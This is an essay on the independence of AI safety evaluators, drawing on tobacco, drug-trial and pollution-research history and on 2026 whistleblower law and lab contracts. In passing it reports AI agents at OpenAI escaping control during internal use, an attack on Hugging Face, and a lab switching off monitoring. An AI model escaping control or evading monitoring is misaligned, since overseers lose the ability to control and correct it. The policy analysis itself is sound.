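Bosten and Kleinberg suggest another comparison for their own field, using researchers who change jobs. Suppose the share of researchers' papers that call for slower development falls from 40 to 25 per cent after they join a lab, but only from 40 to 35 per cent among similar researchers who stay outside. Joining would then be associated with an extra fall of 10 percentage points. Part of that might come from the lab's publication review rather than a change of mind, and some people may have joined because they were already becoming less worried.

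Different people's test results for the same model would be easier to compare than their opinions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers 248 sources of evaluations published after a model's release. In 20 of them, a company reported results for both its own model and its rivals'. Researchers could check whether a company's model does better in these reports than when outsiders run the same tests.

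The most convincing design would assign lab funding by lottery. A funder such as the Alignment Project, which combines public money with contributions from labs, could choose its projects first and then decide at random which ones a lab would pay for. The researchers would know who was paying them. If the lab-funded projects reached more reassuring conclusions, differences between the researchers would be an unlikely explanation. The lottery would not detect bias in which researchers labs choose to fund, though, because chance would decide who received their money.

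Even a clear difference would leave open which group was closer to the truth. For tobacco, that eventually became clear from deaths from lung cancer. For AI, researchers could ask people in every group to forecast whether certain events will happen within a year or two, such as another escape by a lab's agents. They could then give each forecast a Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an escape occurred, someone who had given it an 80 per cent chance would score 0.04, and someone who had given it 30 per cent would score 0.49. If lab-funded forecasters consistently scored worse because their forecasts were too reassuring, that would be good evidence of bias about near-term events, though a person can predict next year's incidents well and still be wrong about extinction.

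## Safeguards on money and publication

Scientific journals began asking authors about company money without proof that it had biased any particular paper. *Nature* adopted its policy in August 2001, after "mounting pressure" (Nicholson 2001, *Beware a conflict of interest*). In the same period, some universities stopped taking tobacco money, medical editors turned against contracts that let sponsors suppress results, and the American government opened a public register of clinical trials. AI researchers could copy these rules now, before anyone has measured a funding effect in their field. But the rules relied on conditions in medicine, such as companies needing to publish in journals, and some of those conditions don't hold at AI labs.

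### Disclosure

Disclosure rules revealed ties that readers could not see before. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Only one of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported financial ties between its investigators and industry. Medical editors then began asking for disclosure statements. Eighteen of the 25 later trials included one, and in all 18 at least one author consulted for industry. Such ties were probably common in the earlier trials too.

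Readers may still not know what to do with the information. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with a jar of coins. Volunteers guessed what the jar was worth and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who knew more about the jar. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. Only some of the volunteers whose advisers gained from high guesses learned of this conflict.

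The advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the conflict. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they earned less than volunteers who weren't told about the conflict. In an invented example, a jar holds $20. An adviser who doesn't disclose her incentive suggests $24, and the volunteer guesses $23. If she discloses it, she suggests $30, and the volunteer subtracts $4 and guesses $26. Cain and colleagues say the advisers exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice and felt freer to mislead someone they had warned.

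Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes. About 92 per cent of people in a pilot test preferred the better die. When advisers who stood to gain recommended the worse one, 52 per cent of people followed the advice when they didn't know about the conflict, and 81 per cent did when the adviser had disclosed it. Those told of the conflict by the adviser trusted the advice less, but felt that refusing it would amount to calling the adviser corrupt. The effect was much weaker when people learned of the conflict privately from someone else.

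Someone reading a journal article is under no such pressure, so the dice experiment probably matters more for doctors and their patients than for AI research. The coin experiment is more worrying for AI research. In a follow-up, people discounted biased advice properly only when they received unbiased advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the biased advice was clearly wrong. Readers of an article about a lab's unreleased model rarely get a second opinion from someone who has studied the model and doesn't depend on the lab.

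Some experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. A safety researcher with a lab grant is usually sincere, so a reader who sees the grant has little idea how much to discount her conclusions. Disclosure is more useful to someone comparing hundreds of papers by funder, who can measure the average difference in their conclusions.

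### What a form would miss

In July 2026 the philosophers Craig Callender and Cailin O'Connor published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require conflict-of-interest statements, partly because AI companies now fund a lot of work on AI ethics. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender (2026) wrote that disclosure norms in their field were "basically non-existent". The letter had about 170 signatures when they wrote this.

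In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar (2026) accepted the case for disclosure but thought the letter focused on the wrong bias. He argued that most philosophical work on AI is already critical and that journals and grant-makers reward people who find problems with AI. Callender replied that a sponsored minority can still do harm, as Fred Singer and a handful of others had done on climate change. Kumar may be right that the field leans towards criticism, but that is a reason to declare more kinds of funding. Kumar himself named the Templeton Foundation among his funders at the end of his essay.

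A form that lists only grants would miss most of the ties that matter at AI labs. Better alternatives include the standard form from the ICMJE, a committee of medical journal editors, and the policy that the publisher Springer sets out in *Competing Interests*. The philosophers' letter, which Leiter Reports quotes at length in *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026), also covers several newer ties.

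| Tie to a lab | Grants-only form | ICMJE form | Springer policy | Philosophers' letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | No | Yes | Yes, including those of a spouse or children | Yes |
| Free use of a model | No | Yes, as a gift or service | Probably, as equipment or supplies | Yes |
| Access to private models or data | No | Arguably, as a service | Unclear | Yes |
| A job the author expects to take | No | Only under "other" interests | Yes, as "anticipated employment" | Not by name |
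| A relative or close friend at the lab | No | Only under "other" interests | Unclear | Yes |

Kumar thinks the letter goes too far in asking about close personal relationships. That may be true for philosophy in general, but in AI safety a co-founder of the largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, and many readers would want to know that.

Job prospects are harder to disclose on a form. "Anticipated employment" covers a job offer that a researcher has accepted, but hardly the hope of getting one. A journal or evaluator could ask about facts instead, such as whether an author had applied to a lab or discussed a job with one in the past two years. It could also add a note to a report if one of its authors joined the lab within a year of publication. It would also help to ask whether the author has signed a promise not to criticise a company, like the one OpenAI used to ask of departing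 staff, and whether the author's main donor holds shares in a lab. An individual researcher may not know about the donor's shares, so her organisation would have to answer that question.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who supports the letter, warned in the comments that long forms might deter people from submitting papers. An organisation could partly address this concern by publishing one up-to-date list of its ties that its authors could cite in every paper.

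### Refusing the money

Some institutions require more than disclosure of tobacco money. *How research institutions are protecting themselves from the tobacco industry's fake science* (2025) covers 44 journals and universities with policies on such money. Of the 23 universities, 18 strictly prohibit tobacco funding. The researchers found these universities by searching for such policies, so bans may be much rarer among universities in general. Callender mentions a milder rule at the University of California, which still accepts tobacco money but puts it through a special review.

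Few universities have done the same with oil money. CAAD quotes one of the researchers behind its figures, who names two exceptions. Cambridge has halted fossil fuel donations, and VU Amsterdam refuses to collaborate with companies that fall outside the Paris climate agreement.

A ban on industry money ends a financial tie, but there is little evidence on whether it makes research more accurate. Its clearest benefit is that it keeps funders from using the institution's name. Jurors in Mississippi in 1990 would have seen a shorter list of universities if more had turned down money from the Council for Tobacco Research. The deans who refused money from the Philip Morris foundation in 2018 prevented it from citing their schools as partners.

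An evaluator can refuse a lab's help without harming its work only if it can get the same thing elsewhere. METR already takes no payment from labs, and it could also give up its free use of their public models if donors paid the normal price. But donors can't buy it a place to work inside Anthropic or the logs of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator that refuses such access on principle stays independent, but it can't examine most of what it set out to evaluate.

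Evaluators could instead refuse particular terms, but they would have to do it together, because if only one rejects a contract that lets the lab block publication, the lab can hire another. If METR, Apollo, SecureBio and the others all rejected it, the lab would have to drop the condition or do without an evaluator the public has reason to trust. Evaluators could use the September letter that Geoffrey Hinton signed as a first draft of their terms. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions include that evaluators should not belong to a lab, do other significant business with one, or take payment that depends on their findings.

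The risk is that a lab would choose to have no evaluator. METR could survive that more easily than a small group whose only project was the evaluation, so established evaluators would need to insist on terms that protect newcomers as well as themselves.

### The right to publish

In 1987 Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare Synthroid, a thyroid drug, with cheaper versions. Synthroid's maker paid for the study. She found that the cheaper drugs worked just as well, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted her article. But her contract required the company's consent to publish. She withdrew the article in 1995, and it did not appear until 1997.

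In September 2001 the editors of several leading medical journals announced that they would reject any study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold the results. A few years later Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed the officials who negotiated trial contracts at 107 American medical schools. More than 85 per cent said their office would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it, but half would let the sponsor write the first draft.

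This suggests that most schools had come to reject the crudest kind of veto, though the survey recorded what officials said they would approve, not what their contracts contained. It also covered only universities, and a company that ran its own trial through a contract research organisation did not need a medical school's permission.

The editors had power over drug companies because an article in a famous journal helps persuade doctors to prescribe a drug. A frontier lab can publish a safety report on its own website the day it releases a model, and millions of people will use the model whether or not a journal has accepted the report. Journal editors therefore cannot make labs give up vetoes over publication. Evaluators could do so by refusing contracts that include a veto, and large customers could help by giving no credit to any evaluation that the lab had the power to suppress.

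The 2026 contracts mostly replace the veto with a right to redact, and security is the best reason to allow redaction. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might contain information that would help someone kill thousands of people, which a drug trial almost never does.

Biologists have also had to decide whether to publish research that could be misused. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details of the methods. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board supported publishing both papers in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Unlike an AI lab deciding whether to publish unfavourable research on its own models,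 the board was not judging findings about a product it sold.

AI evaluations could use a similar outside reader. If a lab claimed that a passage was dangerous, someone with security clearance, for example at the UK AI Security Institute, could read it and decide whether it was. The evaluator would still publish the conclusion. The public could learn a great deal from a statement like "The model gave correct answers on every step we tested", and it would be of little use to a terrorist as long as the steps stayed private.

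A conclusion can itself be dangerous if it points to a fault that the lab has not yet fixed. Computer security researchers often handle this by setting a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A similar deadline would let a lab delay publication of a finding but not prevent it. Some faults in AI models may still have no fix after 90 days, and the outside reader would then have to decide how much to publish. Neither remedy would have helped SecureBio, because Anthropic based its veto on the evaluator's inexperience, not on dangerous information.

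### Registering trials in advance

Researchers who may publish whatever they like can still mislead by choosing which of their results to emphasise. A useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to help on any one measure under the usual statistical test. If a trial tracks 20 unrelated measures, the chance that the drug appears to help on at least one is

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40 per cent.

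A company could then write an article about that measure and leave out most of the others. Registration makes this harder because researchers must publicly record their main measure before they know the results. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in February 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered in time.

Kaplan and Irvin compared trial results from before and after 2000. They counted a trial as positive if it showed a statistically significant benefit on its main measure.

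| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure at the end, almost half of these trials might have counted as positive, which is close to the rate among the earlier trials.

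Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations for the fall in positive results. The share of trials using a placebo stayed about the same (60 per cent before, 64 per cent after), so the fall didn't come from comparing new drugs with good existing ones, which would have made it harder to show a benefit. Industry money doesn't explain it either, because companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, and one would expect that to produce more positive results.

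The study still can't show that registration caused the whole fall. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. For example, heart patients were receiving better routine care by then, which leaves a new drug less room to help. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, according to the dates Kaplan and Irvin list, so they cannot have registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before they began. Their researchers may have fixed the main measure early in private documents, but the public register did not force them to.

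Evidence from cancer drugs is less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, after allowing for trial size, blinding and industry sponsorship. This may be because companies registered the trials they expected to go well. If so, a voluntary register can make a company's research look more honest without revealing its failures.

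Many researchers also failed to register their trials. *Registration of published randomized trials* covered 5,144 trials and estimated that the share registered rose from 25 per cent in 2005 to 52 per cent in 2015, so nearly half were still unregistered ten years after the journals' rule took effect.

Registration does make it possible to count the trials that have no published results. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* sampled 639 registered trials and found articles for 276, or 43 per cent. Some of the other 363 may have been unfinished, and the search may have missed some articles.

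### A register of AI evaluations

A register of AI evaluations would need more detail than a drug register, because testers can change the result by changing how they run the test. Suppose an agent breaks into a computer system on 2 per cent of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably report that it can't break in, while one who lets it try 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it succeed. Both reports are accurate, so testers should set the number of attempts before they start.

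| What the register would record | What it would prevent or reveal |
|---|---|
| The model and the exact checkpoint | A lab releasing a different version from the one it tested |
| Who requested the test and who paid | Differences between the results of different funders |
| The question, and the result that would count as dangerous | Someone moving the threshold after seeing the score |
| The access allowed, such as whether filters were off | A clean result that came from a shallow test |
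| The number of attempts and the computing budget | A tester stopping early, before the model succeeds |
| The date when results are due | A missing report |
| The result, or the reason for withholding it | The difference between an abandoned test and a suppressed one |

Each evaluation would get a number before it began. If a lab registered nine tests for biological weapons and reported on six by the due date, anyone could ask about the other three. The missing reports matter because a clean report is much weaker evidence when the lab picked it from several than when it came from the only test the lab ran.

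Some entries would have to stay partly secret, because public test questions could end up in a model's training data and the lab might not want rivals to know that a new model existed. Instead of the plan itself, the evaluator could deposit a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The public would see only that a test had begun, who was running it and when to expect a result. Once the evaluator published the plan, anyone could use the code to check that it was the original.

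A lab runs far too many tests during training to register them all. The register could begin with every evaluation by an outside organisation and every test that a lab uses to decide on a release under its own safety policy. But a lab might run a test privately and register it only once it knew that the model would pass, so the problem with the cancer trials could recur. An embedded evaluator who could read the lab's internal logs would have some chance of noticing this.

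Outside evaluators could create such a register without anyone's permission, unless their contracts prevent them from mentioning the work. If one had existed in the summer of 2026, it would have listed METR and Redwood's 61-page review of OpenAI's monitoring as a finished report that the public could not read in full. It would be harder to make labs register their internal tests. Medical journals could refuse to publish unregistered trials, but labs can publish results on their own websites without anyone's approval.

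### Arm's-length funding

The Health Effects Institute in Boston is the best-known attempt to make an industry pay for research without letting it control the findings. It began in 1980, when carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's studies of exhaust fumes. Each side pays half of the core budget, but an independent board governs the institute. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor dismissed on President Nixon's orders during Watergate. One committee of scientists oversees the choice of studies, a separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them regardless of which sponsor they favor.

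The Health Effects Institute faced its hardest test in a dispute over a study by Harvard researchers, who had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that death rates, adjusted for smoking and other risks, were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied heavily on the Six Cities study, along with a larger one that used American Cancer Society data, when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised participants confidentiality, so it refused to publish the data and asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis.

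The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team received the confidential data, checked samples of it against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the calculations. In 2000 it reported a difference in death rates of 28 per cent, almost the same as Harvard's figure. The main result held when the team tried many other statistical methods. The team also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths in the larger study.

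The carmakers had helped pay for an institute whose work supported stricter limits on pollution. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the institute's structure worked. Coal-burning power companies had more to lose from limits on fine particles than carmakers did, so the carmakers may have cared less about the answer. The reanalysis also did not end the political argument. In 2018 the EPA itself proposed a rule that would have restricted its use of studies whose data it could not make public.

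The German carmakers Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW later funded a similar research group without a government partner. The group paid for a 2014 experiment in which monkeys breathed exhaust from a Volkswagen. The car contained software that reduced its emissions during laboratory tests. The group had closed by the time the experiment caused a scandal in 2018.

The AI Safety Fund is less independent than the Health Effects Institute, because the labs' industry body runs it and no government helps fund it. The British government's Alignment Project is closer to the institute.

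| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the researchers | If a company dislikes the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and vehicle makers, half each | Scientific committees under an independent board | Carmakers can withdraw, but the public half remains |
| AI Safety Fund | Labs and philanthropists | Reviewers, through a body the labs founded | Labs can withdraw most of the support |
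| Alignment Project | Government, labs and others | The UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI's withdrawal would cost about a fifth of the budget |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with investment by Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic can look for another evaluator |

The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund mainly support research, however. Neither currently gives an evaluator the right to enter a lab.

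### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their faults and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It said that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources", but that the work was too important and urgent to wait.

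Anthropic had taken a similar position before. Its *Charting a path to AI accountability* asked for more funding, especially from government agencies, for research on evaluation. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic also proposed pooled or state funding in a June 2026 policy framework.

Accenture's evaluation fee may be a smaller problem than its other business with Anthropic. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be roughly 0.3 per cent of it. But Accenture also makes money by helping other companies to use Claude. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.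 If an evaluation report drove business customers away from Claude, Accenture could lose much more than its fee. On these facts, Accenture does not appear to meet the condition in the September letter that evaluators have no other significant business with a lab.

Accountants have been in this position. Loewenstein and colleagues note that the firms auditing Enron and WorldCom, which both collapsed in scandal, also sold consulting services and could have lost that business by giving an unfavorable audit. The United States later separated auditing from consulting. The separation between Faculty and Accenture is weaker, because Faculty is a specialist business within the same company.

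Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before its similar one with Anthropic, and The Tribune reports that the evaluation agreement lets Accenture work with other developers. This makes Accenture less dependent on one lab and might help it compare labs, but it also gives Accenture a reason to want businesses to feel comfortable about AI in general.

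Anthropic is right that no pooled fund for embedded evaluators existed when it signed the agreement, but it could have offered to start one with its own money. The labs would need to fix their contributions several years in advance, so that none could cut its share after a bad report. The fund's directors should hold no lab shares and should not depend on donations made from such shares. The fund, not the lab, would decide which evaluators went where. METR plans to pay for its own work at Anthropic, which solves the payment problem, but Anthropic still chose METR.

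The fund would also have to negotiate access to labs' records. A lab would have to agree to open them to evaluators it had not chosen, before it knew what they would find. The Health Effects Institute seldom needed a carmaker's permission to study the air, and Harvard had asked it to take the confidential records it needed for the Six Cities reanalysis. Carmakers had a strong reason to cooperate with the institute, because the EPA could tighten exhaust limits whether or not they helped pay for the research. American labs face no regulator with comparable power over their models, so a lab that disliked the fund's findings could withdraw from the fund with little consequence.

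## Safeguards that depend on law

A lab that signs a good contract with an evaluator this year can refuse to renew it next year. Some protections therefore have to come from a source the lab doesn't control. A statute can bar a company from punishing an employee who warns the authorities, a court can order a company to disclose files it would rather keep private, and a regulator can demand evidence before a product goes on sale.

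### Whistleblower laws

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks the signatories feared came mostly from conduct that was legal. The signatories asked companies to drop the promises of silence they required from staff, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

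California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, met some of these demands. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, including a breach of SB 53's requirements that large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

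| | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" letter | Nobody, since it was only a request | Risks from AI, legal or not | Board, regulators, an independent organisation, then the public | Not binding |
| SB 53 | Employees, with wider rights for safety staff | Violations of law; for safety staff, catastrophic dangers too | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues able to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
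| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, and dangers the company has not dealt with | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers able to act | A bill in Congress |
| EU rules | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | Cover the AI Act since August 2026 |

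The federal bill has sponsors from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Dangerous but legal

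Suppose an engineer finds that her lab has switched off the monitoring for a model that only its staff use. If the lab's published framework promised that monitoring, SB 53 protects her when she reports the breach, whatever her job is. If the framework didn't promise it, she is protected only if she is a covered employee with reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by an AI system without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person.

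A lab can therefore narrow what its staff may safely report by promising less. Nathan Calvin complains, in a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving them out, but their absence makes it harder for the engineer in this example to make a case.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how high the legal threshold for a catastrophic danger is. It killed nobody, and no known estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so an employee who reported it as such a danger would have had to argue that it foreshadowed something far worse. Amodei made that argument in September, and an employee could now quote him. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack had much less to support such an argument.

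The federal bill would cover any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths, but only if the company has failed to respond appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that a company could use any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. They want Congress to delete the condition.

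EU law protects whistleblowers only when they report a breach of the law. But the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a lab that ignored one would probably be breaking the law. Because that duty is broad, EU law probably protects some reports about risk that would otherwise require a broader whistleblower rule.

Amendments narrowed SB 53's protections before it passed. A California Assembly committee analysis lists contractors among the people removed, although labs often hire contractors to attack and test their models. San Francisco Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that some safety organisations, including some that AI firms fund directly, warned states that requiring too much transparency could put leading companies at a competitive disadvantage.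 The funded organisations may have held this view before they took the money, but it suits their sponsors.

### Talking to an evaluator

None of these laws protects reports made to a private evaluator. SB 53 would protect an engineer who told California's attorney general that a monitor was off, but not if she told METR. The "Right to Warn" letter had asked for an independent organisation to be among the protected recipients, but lawmakers left it out. Korbak says he lost his job at OpenAI over his contact with METR.

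The evaluator's own staff have a similar problem. Gitau and colleagues explain that these staff may discover a lab reporting only its flattering test results or misleading a regulator, but often have no paid contract with the lab. The federal bill would probably not cover them. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. There is a precedent for widening protection in American law. Narrow readings had excluded many people from the law protecting those who report shareholder fraud at public companies, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered the staff of those companies' contractors.

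EU rules give broader protection. They cover people who learn of a breach through their work, and they can protect the organisation a whistleblower works for. In principle, a lab could break the law by ending its agreement with an evaluator because one of the evaluator's staff had reported the lab to the authorities. It is doubtful whether an American evaluator could enforce these rules against an American lab.

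Protection is also worth less if the compensation is small. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee who faces retaliation can also sue for damages. The federal bill offers double back pay. An engineer earning $400,000 a year who lost her job and won her case a year later would get $800,000 in back pay, but she might have lost $4 million in unvested shares. The bill also allows compensation for other losses, but Gitau and colleagues say courts have not settled whether these include unvested equity, and they want the bill to name it.

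She would also have to prove why the company dismissed her. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Under the federal bill, an employee would need to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and have the law presume retaliation whenever a dismissal came within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proved otherwise.

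People who campaign for the federal bill helped write the main analyses of it. Karl Koch, whose group helps AI whistleblowers, co-wrote both articles cited here, but the gaps the articles describe are visible in the bill's wording.

### How the tobacco files came out

In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Minnesota sued the cigarette companies the same year to recover what it had spent on treating smokers. During discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, the companies turned over tens of millions of pages.

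The tobacco companies withheld many other documents as confidential legal advice. Because lawyers had helped to choose the industry's research, this claim covered some of the most revealing papers. The court ordered the companies to release thousands of them, because legal privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud. Minnesota settled in May 1998, and 46 other states settled that November. The two agreements put the documents into public archives and closed the Council for Tobacco Research.

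Voluntary access has no equivalent to that court order. Anthropic keeps legally privileged material from METR, and METR can't ask a judge to check whether it is actually privileged. But court-ordered disclosure came late in the tobacco case, with the files released 44 years after the 1954 advertisement.

### Routes into a lab's files

Lawsuits have already revealed some of OpenAI's internal history. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In a deposition released in November 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent to its independent directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. The public learned about the memo two years later, after OpenAI had moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Because the case concerned the company's structure, lawyers had little reason to ask how it tested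 its models.

A lawsuit normally requires a plaintiff who has already been harmed. Minnesota could sue tobacco companies because it had paid for smokers' hospital care, but a catastrophe that AI may cause in the future has no victims yet. Copyright owners and families who blame chatbots for a suicide can sue now, and their lawyers may find evidence of wider safety failures. But courts often keep discovery documents confidential until trial, and a settlement can keep them confidential permanently.

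Stock-market rules require companies to disclose some things before anyone is harmed. Anthropic must now keep investors informed of material risks, and employees who report shareholder fraud have federal protection. If the company told investors that its safeguards worked, an engineer who knew they didn't might be protected in reporting it, even though the danger itself was legal. Faculty's staff might be protected too, because Faculty is an Anthropic contractor. But a danger that doesn't threaten the share price may never appear in a filing, even if it matters to the public.

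Official inquiries are probably the fastest route to evidence about a predicted harm, because a congressional committee doesn't need an injured plaintiff. The twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October could only ask for answers about the dismissals and, as Constantin reports, urge the company to keep its training pause until independent oversight existed. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will control both chambers, and the power to subpoena, from 3 January 2027.

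It is less certain that they will use it on AI safety. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists promised investigations on subjects ranging from chip exports to data centres. It also cites a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

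Companies can use discovery too. In 2025, as part of its defence against Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company or its restructuring plan, including Encode and The Midas Project. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Encode was then co-sponsoring SB 53, and Calvin says OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

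Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether Musk was behind them. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Kwon also said that broad requests and delivery by a deputy were common in litigation.

OpenAI's question about funding was legitimate. Anyone who thinks readers should know when a lab pays a critic should also want to know when the lab's rival does. But a list of donors would have answered it. Messages with lawmakers about a safety bill are much less relevant to Musk's lawsuit. Former employees might also stop talking to a campaigner if they thought OpenAI could obtain the conversation. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great, and that saying so might put his career at risk.

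Tobacco companies did something similar. In 1991 Paul Fischer, a doctor in Georgia, published a study showing that young children recognised the cartoon camel in R.J. Reynolds' advertising. The company later subpoenaed his research records, including the children's names, although he was not a party to the lawsuit. A large company can treat legal fees as a routine expense, but a group with a few staff may lose months of work responding to a subpoena, even if it hands over nothing.

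### Evidence before sale

Since 1938, American law has required drug companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it, so they can't wait for a lawsuit to reveal their evidence. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found its safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey had not predicted those defects, but the law let her delay the drug's approval without proof that it had hurt anyone.

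The EU has come closest to giving a regulator such evidence about AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a lab doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. The AI Act also focuses on models that companies put on the EU market, so the Commission may have little power over one that an American lab uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents escaped.

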